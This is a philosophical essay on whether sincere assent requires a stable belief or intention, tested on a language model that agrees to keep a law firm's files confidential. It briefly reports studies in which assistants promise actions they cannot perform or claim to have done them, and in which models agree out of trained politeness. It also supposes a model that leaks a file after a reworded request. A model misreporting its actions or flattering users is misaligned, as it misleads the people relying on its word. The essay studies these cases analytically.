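# Whether sincere assent requires a stable attitude, and what could show one in a language model

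## What does it mean to assent sincerely?

To assent is to say or signal yes. People assent to claims ("Yes, the shop is shut"), to terms ("A month's notice is fine") and to requests ("Sure, I'll feed the dog"), and they do it with a word, a nod or a signature. A hearer normally takes the yes as a sign that the speaker believes the claim, is willing to accept the terms, or intends to do what was asked. On the ordinary understanding, the assent is sincere if the speaker really has that belief, willingness or intention. Philosophers study assent as a speech act, something people do in speaking, such as asserting, promising or apologising. The question of sincerity now also arises for large language models, the programs that produce a chat assistant's replies. They say "I agree" often and readily, but nobody has settled whether anything in them corresponds to what those words express in a person.

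For example, a law firm might give a language model access to a folder of client files so that it can help with letters. Before the work starts, someone at the firm asks the model to agree not to reveal the contents of files labelled "confidential". The model answers yes. An hour later, in the same conversation, someone may ask what one of those files contains.

### Claims, terms and agreements

The model's yes could be assent to the claim that the labelled files are confidential. It could also be acceptance of the terms on which the firm grants access. Or it could be an agreement in the full sense, which is assent to terms that will govern later conduct, here not disclosing the files' contents when someone asks.

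These jobs differ in the attitude they express. An attitude is a state directed at some content, such as a belief, a preference or an intention. In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, the philosopher John Searle pairs kinds of speech act with the states of mind they express. Stating or claiming that something is so expresses a belief, promising or pledging expresses an intention, and ordering or requesting expresses a desire.

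Claims and promises also differ in how a mistake is corrected. Searle borrows an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If both lists say "bacon" but the man bought pork chops, the detective can correct his list, but the shopper cannot fix his mistake by editing his, because his purchases were supposed to match it. Claims are like the detective's list, so if a model has assented to the claim that a file is confidential and the file turns out to be public, the model should change what it says. Promises are like the shopper's list, so if the model has agreed to keep the file confidential and then discloses it, it cannot correct the mistake by changing its words.

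It is harder to say what attitude someone expresses by accepting terms. In *Agreements, Coercion, and Obligation*, Gilbert (1993) describes a couple dividing the care of a dog. Mike proposes that he walk it at three and Jane feed it at five, and Jane says that's fine. On Gilbert's first sketch, each has intentionally expressed to the other a willingness to accept the arrangement, and this is out in the open between them. People can be willing to accept terms they don't like. Gilbert argues that a woman who signs a contract with a gun at her head has still decided in favour of signing, and so has really agreed. She prefers signing only in the sense that she prefers it to the alternative, but accepting terms doesn't have to express more than that.

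Gilbert also uses the term "act of agreement" for the behaviour that suffices for entering an agreement, provided the other conditions hold. Saying "Sure" to a proposal is enough. A model's typed "yes" plainly qualifies, but whether it expresses any willingness remains open.

### The sincerity condition

A speech act is usually considered sincere if and only if the speaker has the state of mind that the act expresses. Eriksson (2009), in *Straight talk*, calls this view "Sincerity as Showing" and describes it as the orthodox one among philosophers, though he goes on to question it. In the case of the files, a sincere yes requires a belief that they are confidential if it assents to that claim, and an intention to withhold them if it is an agreement to do so.

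The condition works only if a speaker can express a state without having it. Searle says explicitly that a liar still expresses a belief, because the kind of act performed determines what is expressed, whether or not the speaker has the belief. The best-known evidence that assertion is linked to belief is a puzzle named after G. E. Moore. "It is raining and I don't believe it" could well be true, yet it sounds self-defeating whoever says it. "I promise to come but have no intention of coming" is odd in the same way. This evidence is only suggestive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief and Assertion* points out that "It is raining but I have no evidence that it is raining" sounds about as bad, though it doesn't mention belief.

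Someone who assents insincerely has still assented. The same encyclopedia's entry *Speech Acts* follows J. L. Austin in separating misfires, where the act is not performed (a bystander with no authority "names" a ship), from abuses, where it is performed but falls short of its standard. A promise made with no intention of keeping it is an abuse, because the speaker has still promised and the other party may hold them to it. So a finding that the model's yes was insincere would show that the yes was poor evidence of what the model was going to do, but would not by itself show that the firm had no agreement.

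Some philosophers would stop the inquiry here because they think assertion requires deciding to say something that does or does not match one's beliefs, and that language models neither decide nor believe. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) replies that we can call a model's output "quasi-assertion" without showing that it is an inhuman form of communication. That seems right as far as it goes, but the firm still has a practical interest in what underlies the model's "yes", whatever we call it.

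A more serious gap is that the condition doesn't specify how long the intention must last. Read literally, it is met by an intention that forms as the speaker says yes and disappears a second later. Philosophers distinguish an occurrent judgement, the act of taking something to be so at a given moment, from a belief that persists while the person is thinking about something else, and the condition doesn't specify which of them a sincere yes requires. The demand that a sincere yes rest on something lasting therefore adds to the textbook condition and needs its own argument. Related but separate disputes concern speakers who are wrong about their own minds, and whether a belief is a stored state or a pattern of dispositions, meaning tendencies to act, infer and feel in certain ways.

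### What "stable" can mean

The demand is also ambiguous, since people call an attitude stable for at least four reasons.

An attitude may be stable over time, so that the model still intends to withhold the files an hour or a week after agreeing to do so. It may survive rewording, so that a speaker who agrees to "keep the files confidential" also agrees "not to share what is in them". It may be unaffected by irrelevant context, so that an intervening chat about train times doesn't change what the model does when someone requests a file. And it may resist pressure, so that flattery, insistence or a show of annoyance doesn't change it.

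A person's attitude can be stable in one way and unstable in another. A juror can hold one view of a case for three weeks, then abandon it after being shouted at for twenty minutes. A voter may support "help for the poor" and oppose "welfare" year after year. Testing for one kind of stability therefore gives little evidence about the others.

All four need the same qualification. A stable attitude persists unless a relevant reason to change appears; an attitude that nothing could shift would be a fixation. If the firm's client publishes the files, the model has a reason to stop treating them as secret. But reasons can be hard to tell from pressure. A message saying "I'm the senior partner and I need this now" might be evidence that the request is authorised, or it might be a bluff, and the model has only the typed words to go on. Anyone testing stability has to decide in advance which changes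 of mind count as lapses, and readers can fairly dispute that decision.

Whether a speaker can withdraw assent on their own also depends on the kind of assent. Someone who has made a claim may withdraw it without anyone's permission when they learn better, but, as *Speech Acts* notes, someone who has promised generally needs the other party to release them. Someone who has agreed to do something can therefore breach that agreement by changing their mind, even if a similar change would be to a believer's credit.

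### How a language model produces a yes

A language model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, its weights. Training sets them, and in an ordinary conversation they stay fixed. What varies is the context: all the text the model receives before it answers, including instructions and earlier turns. From the weights and the context the program computes a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. In symbols, it computes

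P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁),

the probability of the nth token given all those before it. It then selects a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation. A setting called temperature governs the selection. At zero the program takes the most probable token each time; above zero, as *LLMbench* (2026), a tool for comparing model outputs, explains, it samples, so that less probable tokens sometimes come up.

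Suppose that after the firm's question the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, "no" 0.2, and other openings, such as a request for details, the remaining 0.1. If the firm asks ten times, each in a fresh conversation, and the program samples from those probabilities, the firm can expect a yes about 7 times. The weights, wording and context are the same in every run, so the probabilities are too. It is not obvious whether a constant 0.7 probability of "yes" could amount to an attitude, or to part of one.

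Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose something close to that. They add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting to a claim ("yes", "yeah", "indeed"), do the same for the ways of dissenting, and define the model's degree of belief in the claim as

assent ÷ (assent + dissent).

If the question were whether the files are confidential, the figures above would give 0.7 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.78. The proposal assumes that the model has beliefs, which Hofweber and colleagues doubt for models trained only to continue text, and it fails for any model that can answer contrary to its beliefs. The second restriction is a serious problem here, because the ratio measures the model's readiness to say yes, and judging sincerity requires knowing whether that readiness reflects a belief.

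Real models do split in this way. In *Demystifying the oracle*, Tufino (2026) built a version of Twenty Questions in which the instructions tell the model that it is thinking of an object, but nothing determines which object. Using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, he established that the object was man-made, then asked sixteen times, from the same history, whether it was relatively small. The model said yes fourteen times and no twice. Continuing the game from a yes led to a lamp, and continuing from a no led to a car. Tufino concludes that the model holds no fixed internal truth. That conclusion is fair for this game, but the game was designed to leave the answer open, and he adds that questions with a clear answer get more consistent replies. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) likewise found that strong models of that year, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, nearly always gave the same answer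 when a yes/no question was rephrased, while weaker ones such as Llama 3.1 came closer to an even split. The figure of seven in ten is therefore an illustration, and a current model might well agree to confidentiality every time.

Repeating a question also tests something different from rewording it. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compared the two at the same temperature, scoring whether answers were correct. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, two runs of the model Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when the wordings were different but equivalent. Rewording produced more disagreement in 11 of the 12 pairings of model and question set. The exception was a model that got only about 1% of its questions right, which leaves little room for disagreement. So a model's answering yes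 ten times to one wording would be weak evidence that it would answer yes to another.

After training a model on text, developers commonly adjust its weights again to favour answers that human raters approve, as Hofweber and colleagues describe. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that this rewards courtesy to the user over concern for truth. If so, the model will tend to agree when politely asked to, whatever else is going on inside it.

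### The two questions

Even a sincere agreement can fail if the speaker has no means of keeping it. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, study assistants that say "I'll remind you tomorrow" although they will not run again until the user writes. They sent 293 requests for reminders, callbacks and similar tasks to four small open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). With no tools and no information about their own set-up, the models promised something impossible, or claimed to have already done it, in 45.9% of replies. A frontier model, GPT-6.1 Sol, did so in 4.4%, though it also labelled the replies. When Tang and colleagues checked the automatic labels against human ones, they found that the automatic labelling tended to flag too many replies, so the true rates may be somewhat lower. They classify a promise as empty based only on the model's tools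 and set-up, not on what the model believes or intends.

Secrecy was not among their requests, but the distinction still applies. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the surrounding software re-sends the conversation each time. Within one conversation, the model's agreement about the files stays in the context, and the model can decline to disclose them when someone asks. In a new conversation with the same folder, the model has no agreement to act on unless the software has saved it. A leak there might be evidence about the firm's software, but it would be very little evidence about the model's sincerity.

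Suppose, then, that the model can keep the agreement because the files, its yes and the later request are all in one conversation. Must a stable attitude underlie that yes for it to be sincere, and if so, stable in which of the four senses? And what could show that a model has such an attitude, when it is so easy to get a yes from it?

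## Is a belief or preference a stored state or a pattern of dispositions?

Whether sincere assent requires a stable attitude depends on what an attitude is, and philosophers disagree about that even for ordinary human beliefs. Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act, feel and reason in certain ways. Representationalists hold that it is to have a representation stored in the mind, which causes the believer to act, feel and reason in those ways. The two sides mostly agree on what a typical believer does, but they disagree about whether people, and possibly language models, that do only part of it have the belief.

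### The stereotype of a belief

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has defended dispositionalism for more than twenty years. His version, set out in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002), combines two everyday notions, disposition and stereotype. A disposition is an object's tendency to enter a certain state under certain conditions, such as salt's tendency to dissolve in water. A stereotype is a cluster of properties that people associate with a thing, as they associate stripes and four legs with tigers. A tiger that has lost a leg is still a tiger, though not a stereotypical one.

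A dispositional stereotype is a cluster of tendencies. The stereotype for being hot-tempered includes reacting angrily to small provocations and cooling off slowly after a fight, and anyone who fits it well enough is hot-tempered. Schwitzgebel thinks that, in the same way, anyone who fits the stereotype for believing something well enough believes it.

Suppose Joe believes there is beer in his fridge. Some of the dispositions that go with this belief are behavioural, such as his tendency to say so if the subject comes up and to look there if he wants a beer. Others are phenomenal, meaning they concern conscious experience, such as his disposition to feel surprised if he found no beer. Others are cognitive, such as his readiness to conclude that there is beer in the house. Nobody could list all these dispositions, but people agree fairly well on which are most central. On this account, to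 believe that P is just to match the stereotype for believing that P closely enough and in the respects that matter.

So no single disposition is necessary or sufficient for belief. Schwitzgebel considers the most tempting candidate for a sufficient one, feeling assent when one says the sentence to oneself, and rejects it because people can feel assent to sentences they don't properly understand and to things they are deceiving themselves about. If felt assent can leave it in doubt whether a person believes something, typed assent from a model certainly can too. The ratio of assent to dissent that Hofweber and colleagues propose as a model's degree of belief would capture only one of the indefinitely many dispositions involved.

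The dispositions also hold only if all else is equal. Joe may be too stingy to mention his beer to a thirsty guest and still believe he has it. Schwitzgebel counts this as an excuse, along with threats, blackouts, a wish to deceive and a failure to understand the question. If Joe denies having beer and nothing of this kind explains the denial, it counts against the belief. Schwitzgebel doubts that any rule could separate the excused failures from the rest, but he thinks two considerations guide us: how widely we can expect the pattern to break down, given that it broke down here, and how much the circumstances in which it breaks down matter to whoever is asking.

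Whether we say someone believes something can also depend on why we are asking. A child has read that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620 but isn't sure whether the Pilgrims were refugees, warriors or Native Americans. We may say she believes it if we want to know how she will do in a quiz on dates, but may not if we want to know what she understands about European settlement. Her state of mind is the same in both cases, but the best way to describe it differs.

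Anyone testing the law firm's model would have to judge excuses in the same way. Suppose the model won't say whether a file is confidential. If its instructions forbid it to discuss the status of files, its refusal is little evidence of whether it takes the file to be confidential. But if it says the file is public when a "confidential" label is in plain view, it is hard to think of an excuse.

Schwitzgebel likes to compare belief to personality. Extraverts have brains that make them outgoing, but being an extravert consists in the outgoing pattern, not in whatever produces it. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”* (2025), he imagines an alien that sees an advertisement for plaid dungarees, recoils in horror and thinks less of anyone who wears them. However different its insides were from ours, most of us would still say it believes plaid dungarees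 are hideous. He calls the general view superficialism because it makes belief depend on readily observed facts rather than underlying machinery, although he counts conscious experience as part of the surface.

Schwitzgebel treats preferences similarly. If someone loves ice cream on some days and detests it on others, and neither grief nor a full stomach explains the difference, he thinks there may be no satisfying answer to the question of whether she really likes it.

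### People who half believe

Schwitzgebel recommends his account mainly for how it handles in-between belief, where it is not quite right to say either that someone believes something or that they don't. In his example, Ellen, who studied Spanish for four years at school, readily agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine. Yet she correctly uses words such as "anarquista", which is masculine when the anarchist is a man. She would withdraw her agreement if one of these words came to mind, but usually none does. We can say that she believes the rule if we are predicting which side she would take in a debate about Spanish nouns, but we shouldn't if we are predicting her mistakes in conversation.

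Geraldine's teenage son smokes marijuana. At lunch she criticizes a friend's parenting because the friend's daughter uses drugs, and sincerely denies that her own son uses them. When he comes home late with bloodshot eyes, she is frightened and suspicious. She would tell her therapist in one mood that he smokes, and take it back in another. Saying that her belief changes with the situation leaves unclear what she believes while she is busy with a client's account and not thinking about her son.

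In *«In-Between Believing» and Degrees of Belief*, Rowbottom (2007) recounts and criticises other cases that Schwitzgebel published in 2001. One concerns Konstantin, who lived across the hall from Schwitzgebel in his first year at university. Schwitzgebel once knew Konstantin's surname well, and by eighty he will have forgotten him altogether. For decades in between, he will remember the name in some circumstances but not in others, and it would be odd to pick a moment at which the belief vanished. Another concerns Roshini, a schoolteacher who always leaves 1 out when she lists the low prime numbers, but sometimes gives her class a definition of "prime" that includes it.

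Schwitzgebel claims that we could know everything about Geraldine and still be unable to class her as believing or not believing. Once we have described how she is disposed to act, feel and reason, there is nothing left to find out about what she "really" believes. He also denies that she is simply unsure, as one might be about a coin toss. Someone who is 60% confident hedges, whereas Geraldine is quite confident at lunch and quite confident of the opposite at two in the morning.

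A language model could easily show the same pattern. Suppose the firm's model refuses every request that names a confidential file, but puts half the file into its summary when a clerk asks for "some background on the client". Asked directly, it would affirm with full confidence that the file is confidential, so measuring its confidence in that answer would not reveal the problem. The problem would be more like Ellen's than a gambler's, because the model fails to connect what it affirms with what it is doing.

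### Belief as storage

Representationalists think the dispositional account leaves out what causes behavior. On their view, Joe walks to the fridge because something in him that represents beer as being there combines with his wish for a drink. Their traditional metaphor is a "belief box" and a "desire box", neither of which is meant to be a place in the brain. A representation is in the belief box if it interacts with other representations the way beliefs do. The same representation in the desire box would be a desire, which explains how a person can believe, hope or fear the same thing.

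Schwitzgebel objects that a representation is either there or not there, while Geraldine and Ellen are neither clearly believers nor clearly non-believers. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, reply that he has overlooked the difference between storing a representation and accessing it. On their account, Konstantin's surname is still in memory but has become harder to access, which is why a hint or a multiple-choice list can bring it back. In another of Schwitzgebel's cases, Antonio is sure in church that there is a higher power but doesn't defend religion in debate. Moore and Botterill suggest that he holds conflicting beliefs and that the occasion determines which of them guides him. The same explanation would suit Geraldine.

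They find another mechanism in the case of Ben, who reads an email saying that a bridge on his route to work will be closed. He complains to his wife and plans a detour, but the next morning he drives straight towards the bridge. Perhaps he still acts on an older belief that the bridge is open when he is half awake, or perhaps he is just driving out of habit.

The storage account has an advantage here because different causes call for different remedies. Someone struggling to recall Konstantin's name needs a hint, while Antonio needs to make up his mind. Each of them partly matches a stereotype, but knowing that doesn't help much in choosing a remedy. Schwitzgebel does sort in-between cases into recognisable patterns in his 2002 paper, including partial forgetting and self-deception, based on what the person does in which circumstances. He leaves the causes to further research.

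Moore and Botterill also deny that representationalists must always give a yes-or-no answer about whether a person really believes something. A representation may influence behaviour every day or once in a lifetime, and it may affect all of a person's thinking or one small part of it. They see no need for a rule about where on those scales real belief begins. So the two accounts can agree that Geraldine's case has no clear answer, but they still disagree about whether something further inside her explains this and is part of what belief is.

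### Shifting degrees of belief

Rowbottom takes neither side. He thinks that ordinary degrees of belief can already handle the in-between cases. A degree of belief is a number from 0, for certainty that a claim is false, to 1, for certainty that it is true. Such numbers depend on background information. If D(p, B) is a person's degree of belief in p given background information B, there is nothing inconsistent in

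D(p, B) = 0 and D(p, B₁) = 1,

provided that B and B₁ differ. Rowbottom says that his criticism covers the 2002 cases as well, and Ellen's fits it nicely. With "mesa" and "niña" in mind her degree of belief in the rule is close to 1, and with "anarquista" in mind it is close to 0.

Antonio is harder to fit in, because what changes in church seems to be his feelings rather than his information. Rowbottom answers with Frank Ramsey's remark that nobody feels strongly about things they take for granted, which makes feeling a poor measure of belief. Ramsey proposed measuring belief by betting instead. If Antonio's bets on God's existence rose and fell with his mood, although he had learned nothing new, Rowbottom would say that his degree of belief was unstable. He suggests that in-between belief might simply be a degree of belief that is highly sensitive to context. He later defended and refined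 this "shifting view" in *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?*, applying it to people who act against what they sincerely profess. Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, treats such people as in-between believers.

The shifting view is more precise than talk of stereotypes, but the two may conflict less than they seem to. If Geraldine's number changes with her circumstances, no single number represents what she believes throughout her work on her client's account. The way her number depends on her circumstances stays the same from lunch to the small hours, and that pattern is a set of dispositions. A language model can be described the same way, since it computes its probability of "yes" afresh from each context. A tester who knows the 0.7 from the earlier example therefore knows the model's probability for only one wording of one question.

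Rowbottom also objects that someone can match only part of the stereotype for a belief even when there is plainly a fact about what they believe. For example, a prankster is sure that the ice on a pond is dangerously thin. He skates warily and shudders at the thought of falling in, but he warns nobody and won't agree with people who say the ice is thin, because he would love to see someone go through it. Rowbottom acknowledges that Schwitzgebel's later discussion of excuses addresses this problem, because the prankster's malice excuses his silence.

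His other complaint is harder to dismiss. Schwitzgebel says, roughly, that the greater the proportion of the stereotypical dispositions a person has, the more apt it is to say that they believe. But if the list of dispositions has no end, it is unclear what the proportion is a proportion of. Schwitzgebel leaves the matter to the judgement of whoever is describing the person, which works well enough in conversation but less well in testing. If a model passes 90 of 100 prompts, the score covers only the prompts somebody chose and doesn't measure how much of the stereotype the model fits.

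### The evidence from psychology

Schwitzgebel names Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum among the critics who consider the dispositional approach unscientific. These critics argue that a science of belief should study the architecture underlying the dispositions and define belief in terms of that architecture.

Representationalists can cite experiments in support. In 1956 Jerome Bruner and colleagues reported that people asked to make a pile of the spades and clubs from a deck of cards worked faster and made fewer errors than people asked to make a pile of the cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts, even though the two piles are identical. If each sorter works from a mental representation of the task, the difference makes sense, because only the second representation contains negations, which take time to process. A dispositionalist can say that people who believe they have the negative task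 are disposed to sort slowly, but that restates the finding without explaining it.

In 1959, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had people spend time turning knobs, a task designed to be dull, and then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that it was fun. Those paid $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those paid $20 did. On the usual explanation, $20 was reason enough to lie, while people who had lied for $1 felt an uncomfortable conflict between what they had done and their belief that they were decent. They relieved it by coming to believe that the task hadn't been so bad. This explanation treats beliefs as states that clash with one another and cause changes, and representationalists argue that a pattern of dispositions is the wrong sort of thing to do that.

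Schwitzgebel does not object to studying architecture, but replies that this produces a science of human, or perhaps mammalian, belief. If we want to ask whether an alien or a computer believes something, our definition of belief should not depend on the details of human brains. Psychologists can study extraversion scientifically without knowing how neurons produce it. We also cite dispositions as causes, as when we say that a glass broke because it was fragile.

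He adds that taking storage literally leads to pseudo-puzzles, such as how many beliefs a person has stored. Someone who thinks there are eight planets presumably also thinks there are fewer than 127. Is that a second stored belief? Representationalists have a fair answer to this question. Working something out should take longer than retrieving it, so reaction times can help tell the two apart.

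The experiments are good evidence that people have structured representations and that these produce many of the dispositions associated with belief. They are weaker evidence that belief requires such representations. A dispositionalist can accept every finding and say that psychologists have discovered what produces the pattern of dispositions in humans, as they might one day discover what produces extraversion. Because the experiments studied people, they don't show whether a language model stores anything comparable. To settle that, researchers have to examine models, for example with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity.

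### Socrates and the hemlock

Moore and Botterill's main objection, which they call the argument from interactive function, doesn't depend on any experiment. If you thought a cup contained hemlock, you would probably not drink from it, but Socrates was certain that his did and drank it anyway. What a belief leads someone to do depends on everything else they believe, want and fear, so Moore and Botterill conclude that most beliefs have no typical manifestations.

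In their view, examples like the beer in the fridge mislead because they come from a small class of beliefs connected to very common desires. If the belief is that it is 6.30 in the morning, someone who wants more sleep will turn over, someone with a train to catch will leap out of bed, and a full list would have to cover every other desire and situation. The belief that Napoleon died on St Helena has hardly any connection with what most people want. About all one can say of someone who believes it is that she will answer yes when asked, if she wants to be informative. They compare the dispositional account to defining the distance between two places by how long the journey takes by various means, with limping listed as an exception.

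They argue that personality traits differ from beliefs. Greed has characteristic outward signs, but a belief is a piece of information, which doesn't incline anyone to act until it is combined with a desire.

Schwitzgebel already accepts much of this. In his 2002 paper, he grants that Geronimo, who believes that his aunt is about to arrive at the station, will go there to meet her only if he wants to. Schwitzgebel can mention desires when describing the stereotype because he was never trying to translate talk of belief into talk of behaviour. In 2025 he went further and counted dispositions that vary with desire as part of the belief. For example, someone who finds plaid dungarees hideous is disposed to avoid them, but also to wear them in the rare case where she wants to repel a suitor. The list of such dispositions is endless, but ordinary people can add to it whenever they need to.

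That answer leaves open how people produce the new items. A representationalist will say that they start from what the belief is about, add a desire, and work out what would follow, so the content comes before the dispositions. Moore and Botterill seem right that no checklist of behaviour could define a belief independently of the believer's other attitudes. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants such a checklist, but a smaller problem for Schwitzgebel, who says he doesn't have a checklist of this kind.

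Their argument also gives a reason for caution about inferring beliefs from behaviour. If the firm's model discloses a file, it might still have the information that the file is confidential, but another tendency, such as giving users what they ask for, might have outweighed it. A leak alone doesn't prove that the model lacked the belief, just as Socrates' drinking the hemlock doesn't prove that he thought it was wine.

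The objection is much weaker against a dispositional account of intentions. An intention to keep a file secret by itself inclines whoever has it not to disclose the file. In that respect it is more like greed than like knowing the time, which inclines someone to act only when combined with a desire. Since an agreement expresses an intention, the dispositional account is easier to defend for agreements than for claims.

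### Belief with an asterisk

Schwitzgebel's account is hard to apply to language models because it depends partly on conscious experience. His stereotypes include feelings of surprise, confidence and doubt, so an entity with no experiences could be at best an in-between believer. He doesn't expect agreement soon on whether any AI system has experiences. People will still want to say what a system "thinks" or "knows", such as whether a nursing robot "knows" which drawer a patient's pills are in, because this helps them predict what it will do.

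He therefore introduces belief*, which needs the behavioural and inferential pattern of belief and leaves consciousness aside. Schwitzgebel proposes that a language model might have a belief* that P if it meets five conditions:

1. Asked directly about P, it would consistently answer P or something to the same effect.
2. It would often produce P, or text that fits with P, when P bears on something else it is writing.
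3. It would rarely deny P, write what a reader would take as a profession of ignorance about P, or deny what plainly follows from P given its other beliefs*.
4. When P and its other beliefs* plainly imply some further claim Q, and Q matters to what it is about to write, it would commonly write Q or enter a state that makes writing Q later easier.
5. These dispositions are relatively stable unless new evidence against P appears.

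Suppose that P is "the Harlow file is confidential". The firm's model would have to say so when asked, mention it when someone proposes attaching the file to an email, avoid calling the file public, and conclude that a summary of the file is sensitive too. It would have to keep doing this until it got some reason to think the file's status had changed, and a clerk merely repeating the request is not such a reason.

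The fifth condition makes stability a requirement for having a belief*. The requirement is modest, since "relatively" leaves room for lapses. It also applies only to beliefs. Schwitzgebel gives no matching list for an intention*, although one could write it along the same lines, with refusals and plans in place of answers.

When he applied the conditions in 2025, he concluded that the language models of the time did not generally meet them, because they made things up too often, changed their answers, lost track of their commitments, and drew inconsistent inferences. When asked whether waffles are better than eggs, ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes favoured waffles, sometimes favoured eggs, and sometimes declined to choose unless pressed. On 11 March 2025 he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, explaining that the element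 must have atomic number 27 and that this was iron. It then listed iron as number 26 and cobalt as number 27, and changed its answer to cobalt, which is correct.

He made an exception for common knowledge. He found that models were very stable on facts such as Paris being the capital of France and used those facts well in inference, and he thought this was probably enough for belief*. He warned against setting too high a standard, given how inconsistent people are, and recommended asking only whether the description is good enough for the purpose at hand.

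Newer models have since replaced both of these, so the examples show how to apply the conditions but provide little evidence about what a current model would do. They were also illustrations, not a systematic test. The waffles case is more instructive for questions about assent. A more capable model can be expected to stop making the chemistry error, but the waffles question has no correct answer for it to converge on. If a later model always chose waffles, its developers would have had to give it something like a taste, perhaps unintentionally.

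The philosopher David Chalmers uses a related notion, the quasi-belief, which also leaves open whether the system has beliefs in the full sense. He claims that a core of consistency is enough for quasi-beliefs, even if there is some inconsistency outside that core. He and Schwitzgebel could differ only in emphasis when describing the same model, with Chalmers stressing the consistent core and Schwitzgebel the inconsistency around it. Neither could easily credit a model with an attitude on a subject where its answers had no consistent core.

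### What a wavering yes would mean

Suppose the firm's model agrees to keep the labelled files confidential, turns down nine requests for them, and gives in to a tenth that differs only in wording. A dispositionalist will first look for an excuse, such as phrasing so odd that the model had no way of connecting the request with the files. If there is no excuse, the lapse counts against the model's having had the intention, because dispositionalists treat robustness as part of having an attitude. Robustness comes in degrees, so the model may have had most of what it takes to intend to keep the files confidential. There may then be no better answer to whether it really intended to than a description of when it refuses and when it gives in.

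A representationalist can say that the model had the intention all along and that the tenth wording failed to activate it, just as Ben failed to recall the closed bridge on a groggy morning. This makes the representationalist slower to infer insincerity from a lapse. But the claim needs evidence, since anyone could excuse any failure by supposing a hidden state. Someone would have to find the state, or at least show that the right prompt reliably brings it back. The words of the agreement, which are still in the conversation, would not be enough. They are available to the model much as a note on the fridge is available to Joe, and a note that he never consults is not one of his beliefs.

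## Can someone assent sincerely without a settled attitude?

A short argument supports the demand that a sincere yes rest on something stable. It joins the textbook sincerity condition to the dispositional account of attitudes:

1. Assent is sincere only if the speaker has the attitude it expresses.
2. To have an attitude is to have a robust pattern of dispositions.
3. So assent is sincere only if the speaker has a robust pattern of dispositions.

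If the argument works, the law firm can judge whether the model's agreement was sincere by what the model would do in other situations. Suppose the model agrees to keep the labelled files confidential but would give one to anyone who asked for "background". Then it lacks the pattern, so its agreement was insincere, however straightforward it looked.

"Robust", though, can mean either that a pattern of dispositions covers many situations or that it lasts a long time. If someone melts down a wine glass a minute after making it, the glass was still fragile for that minute, because it would have broken if dropped, struck or sat on. Likewise, a speaker who says yes could be disposed at that moment to act on what they assented to in all sorts of circumstances, and lose those dispositions by the evening. Schwitzgebel allows for this when he discusses Ben, the driver who forgets about the closed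 bridge. Just after reading the email, Ben may have all the right dispositions, and so fully believe that the bridge is closed, even though he later loses some of them.

So even if both premises are true, and both are open to dispute, the argument shows at most that a sincere speaker's attitude must be broad at the time, so that the speaker would still have said yes if someone had reworded the question, chatted about trains first or applied some pressure. It doesn't show that the attitude must last.

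### Speakers who are wrong about themselves

In *How to Express Implicit Attitudes*, Unnsteinsson (2023) calls the belief condition on sincere assertion about as close to a consensus as the literature gets. But people make mistakes about their own minds, which is a problem for the condition. Eriksson imagines Michael, who thinks he likes cherries but doesn't. When someone asks about his tastes, he says "Cherries, yummy". He doesn't have the attitude his words express, but he is trying to present himself as he is, so calling him insincere seems harsh. Sara likes vanilla ice cream without knowing it. She wants to get into an ice-cream factory to stop production, and the guards turn away anyone they think dislikes vanilla, so she tells them she loves it. Her words match her taste, but she is trying to deceive them.

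Eriksson doesn't think these cases refute the orthodox condition. He thinks people disagree about them because they have more than one conception of sincerity. Chan and Kahane (2011), in *The Trouble with Being Sincere*, are less forgiving. They consider the view that an assertion is insincere if and only if the speaker doesn't believe it, along with four replacements. On these, an assertion is insincere if the speaker

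- does not express a belief in it;
- does not believe that they believe it;
- does not assent to it, where assent is a state of mind and not the saying of yes; or
- does not express any of these states.

Chan and Kahane argue that the original and all four replacements face counterexamples.

The replacements run into difficulty. D. H. Mellor proposed in 1978 that sincere speakers say what they believe they believe, which gives the intuitive verdict on both Michael and Sara. But suppose a therapist persuades a man that deep down he believes his brother cheated him over a will. The man accepts this, although it seems obvious to him whenever he thinks about the will that his brother was honest. If he tells a cousin "My brother cheated me", he says what he believes he believes, even though it strikes him as false. Requiring him to assent inwardly to what he says would deal with this case, but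 not with all of them.

One difficult case is a story about St Athanasius. His persecutors met him as he was rowing on a river and asked where the traitor Athanasius was. "Not far away," he said, and rowed on. He believed what he said, knew that he believed it and inwardly assented to it, but he was obviously trying to mislead them. It seems fair to say that he was sincere about where Athanasius was and deceptive about his own identity, which suggests that a speaker can be sincere about one thing while misleading people about another.

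Hinchman (2013), in *Assertion, Sincerity, and Knowledge*, describes a speaker who helpfully says something she doesn't believe. Sheila, who is allergic to nuts, has split a muffin with Aaron, who merely dislikes their taste. He asks whether it contains any. She thinks it very unlikely, and the subway doors are about to close, so she tells him it doesn't without explaining further. But she hasn't concluded for her own purposes that the muffin is nut-free, because a mistake could put her in the emergency room. Hinchman argues that her answer is proper, and concludes that either sincerity is not a norm of assertion or it doesn't require belief.

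One could save the link between sincerity and belief by letting belief vary with context. Clarke, in *Assertion, Belief, and Context*, argues that whether someone believes a claim depends on which possibilities they are considering, so the same state of mind can amount to belief in one context and not in another. On a view like this, Sheila might count as believing that the muffin is safe for Aaron but not that it is safe for her. This gives little support to the demand for stability, because a belief of this kind need not survive a change of context.

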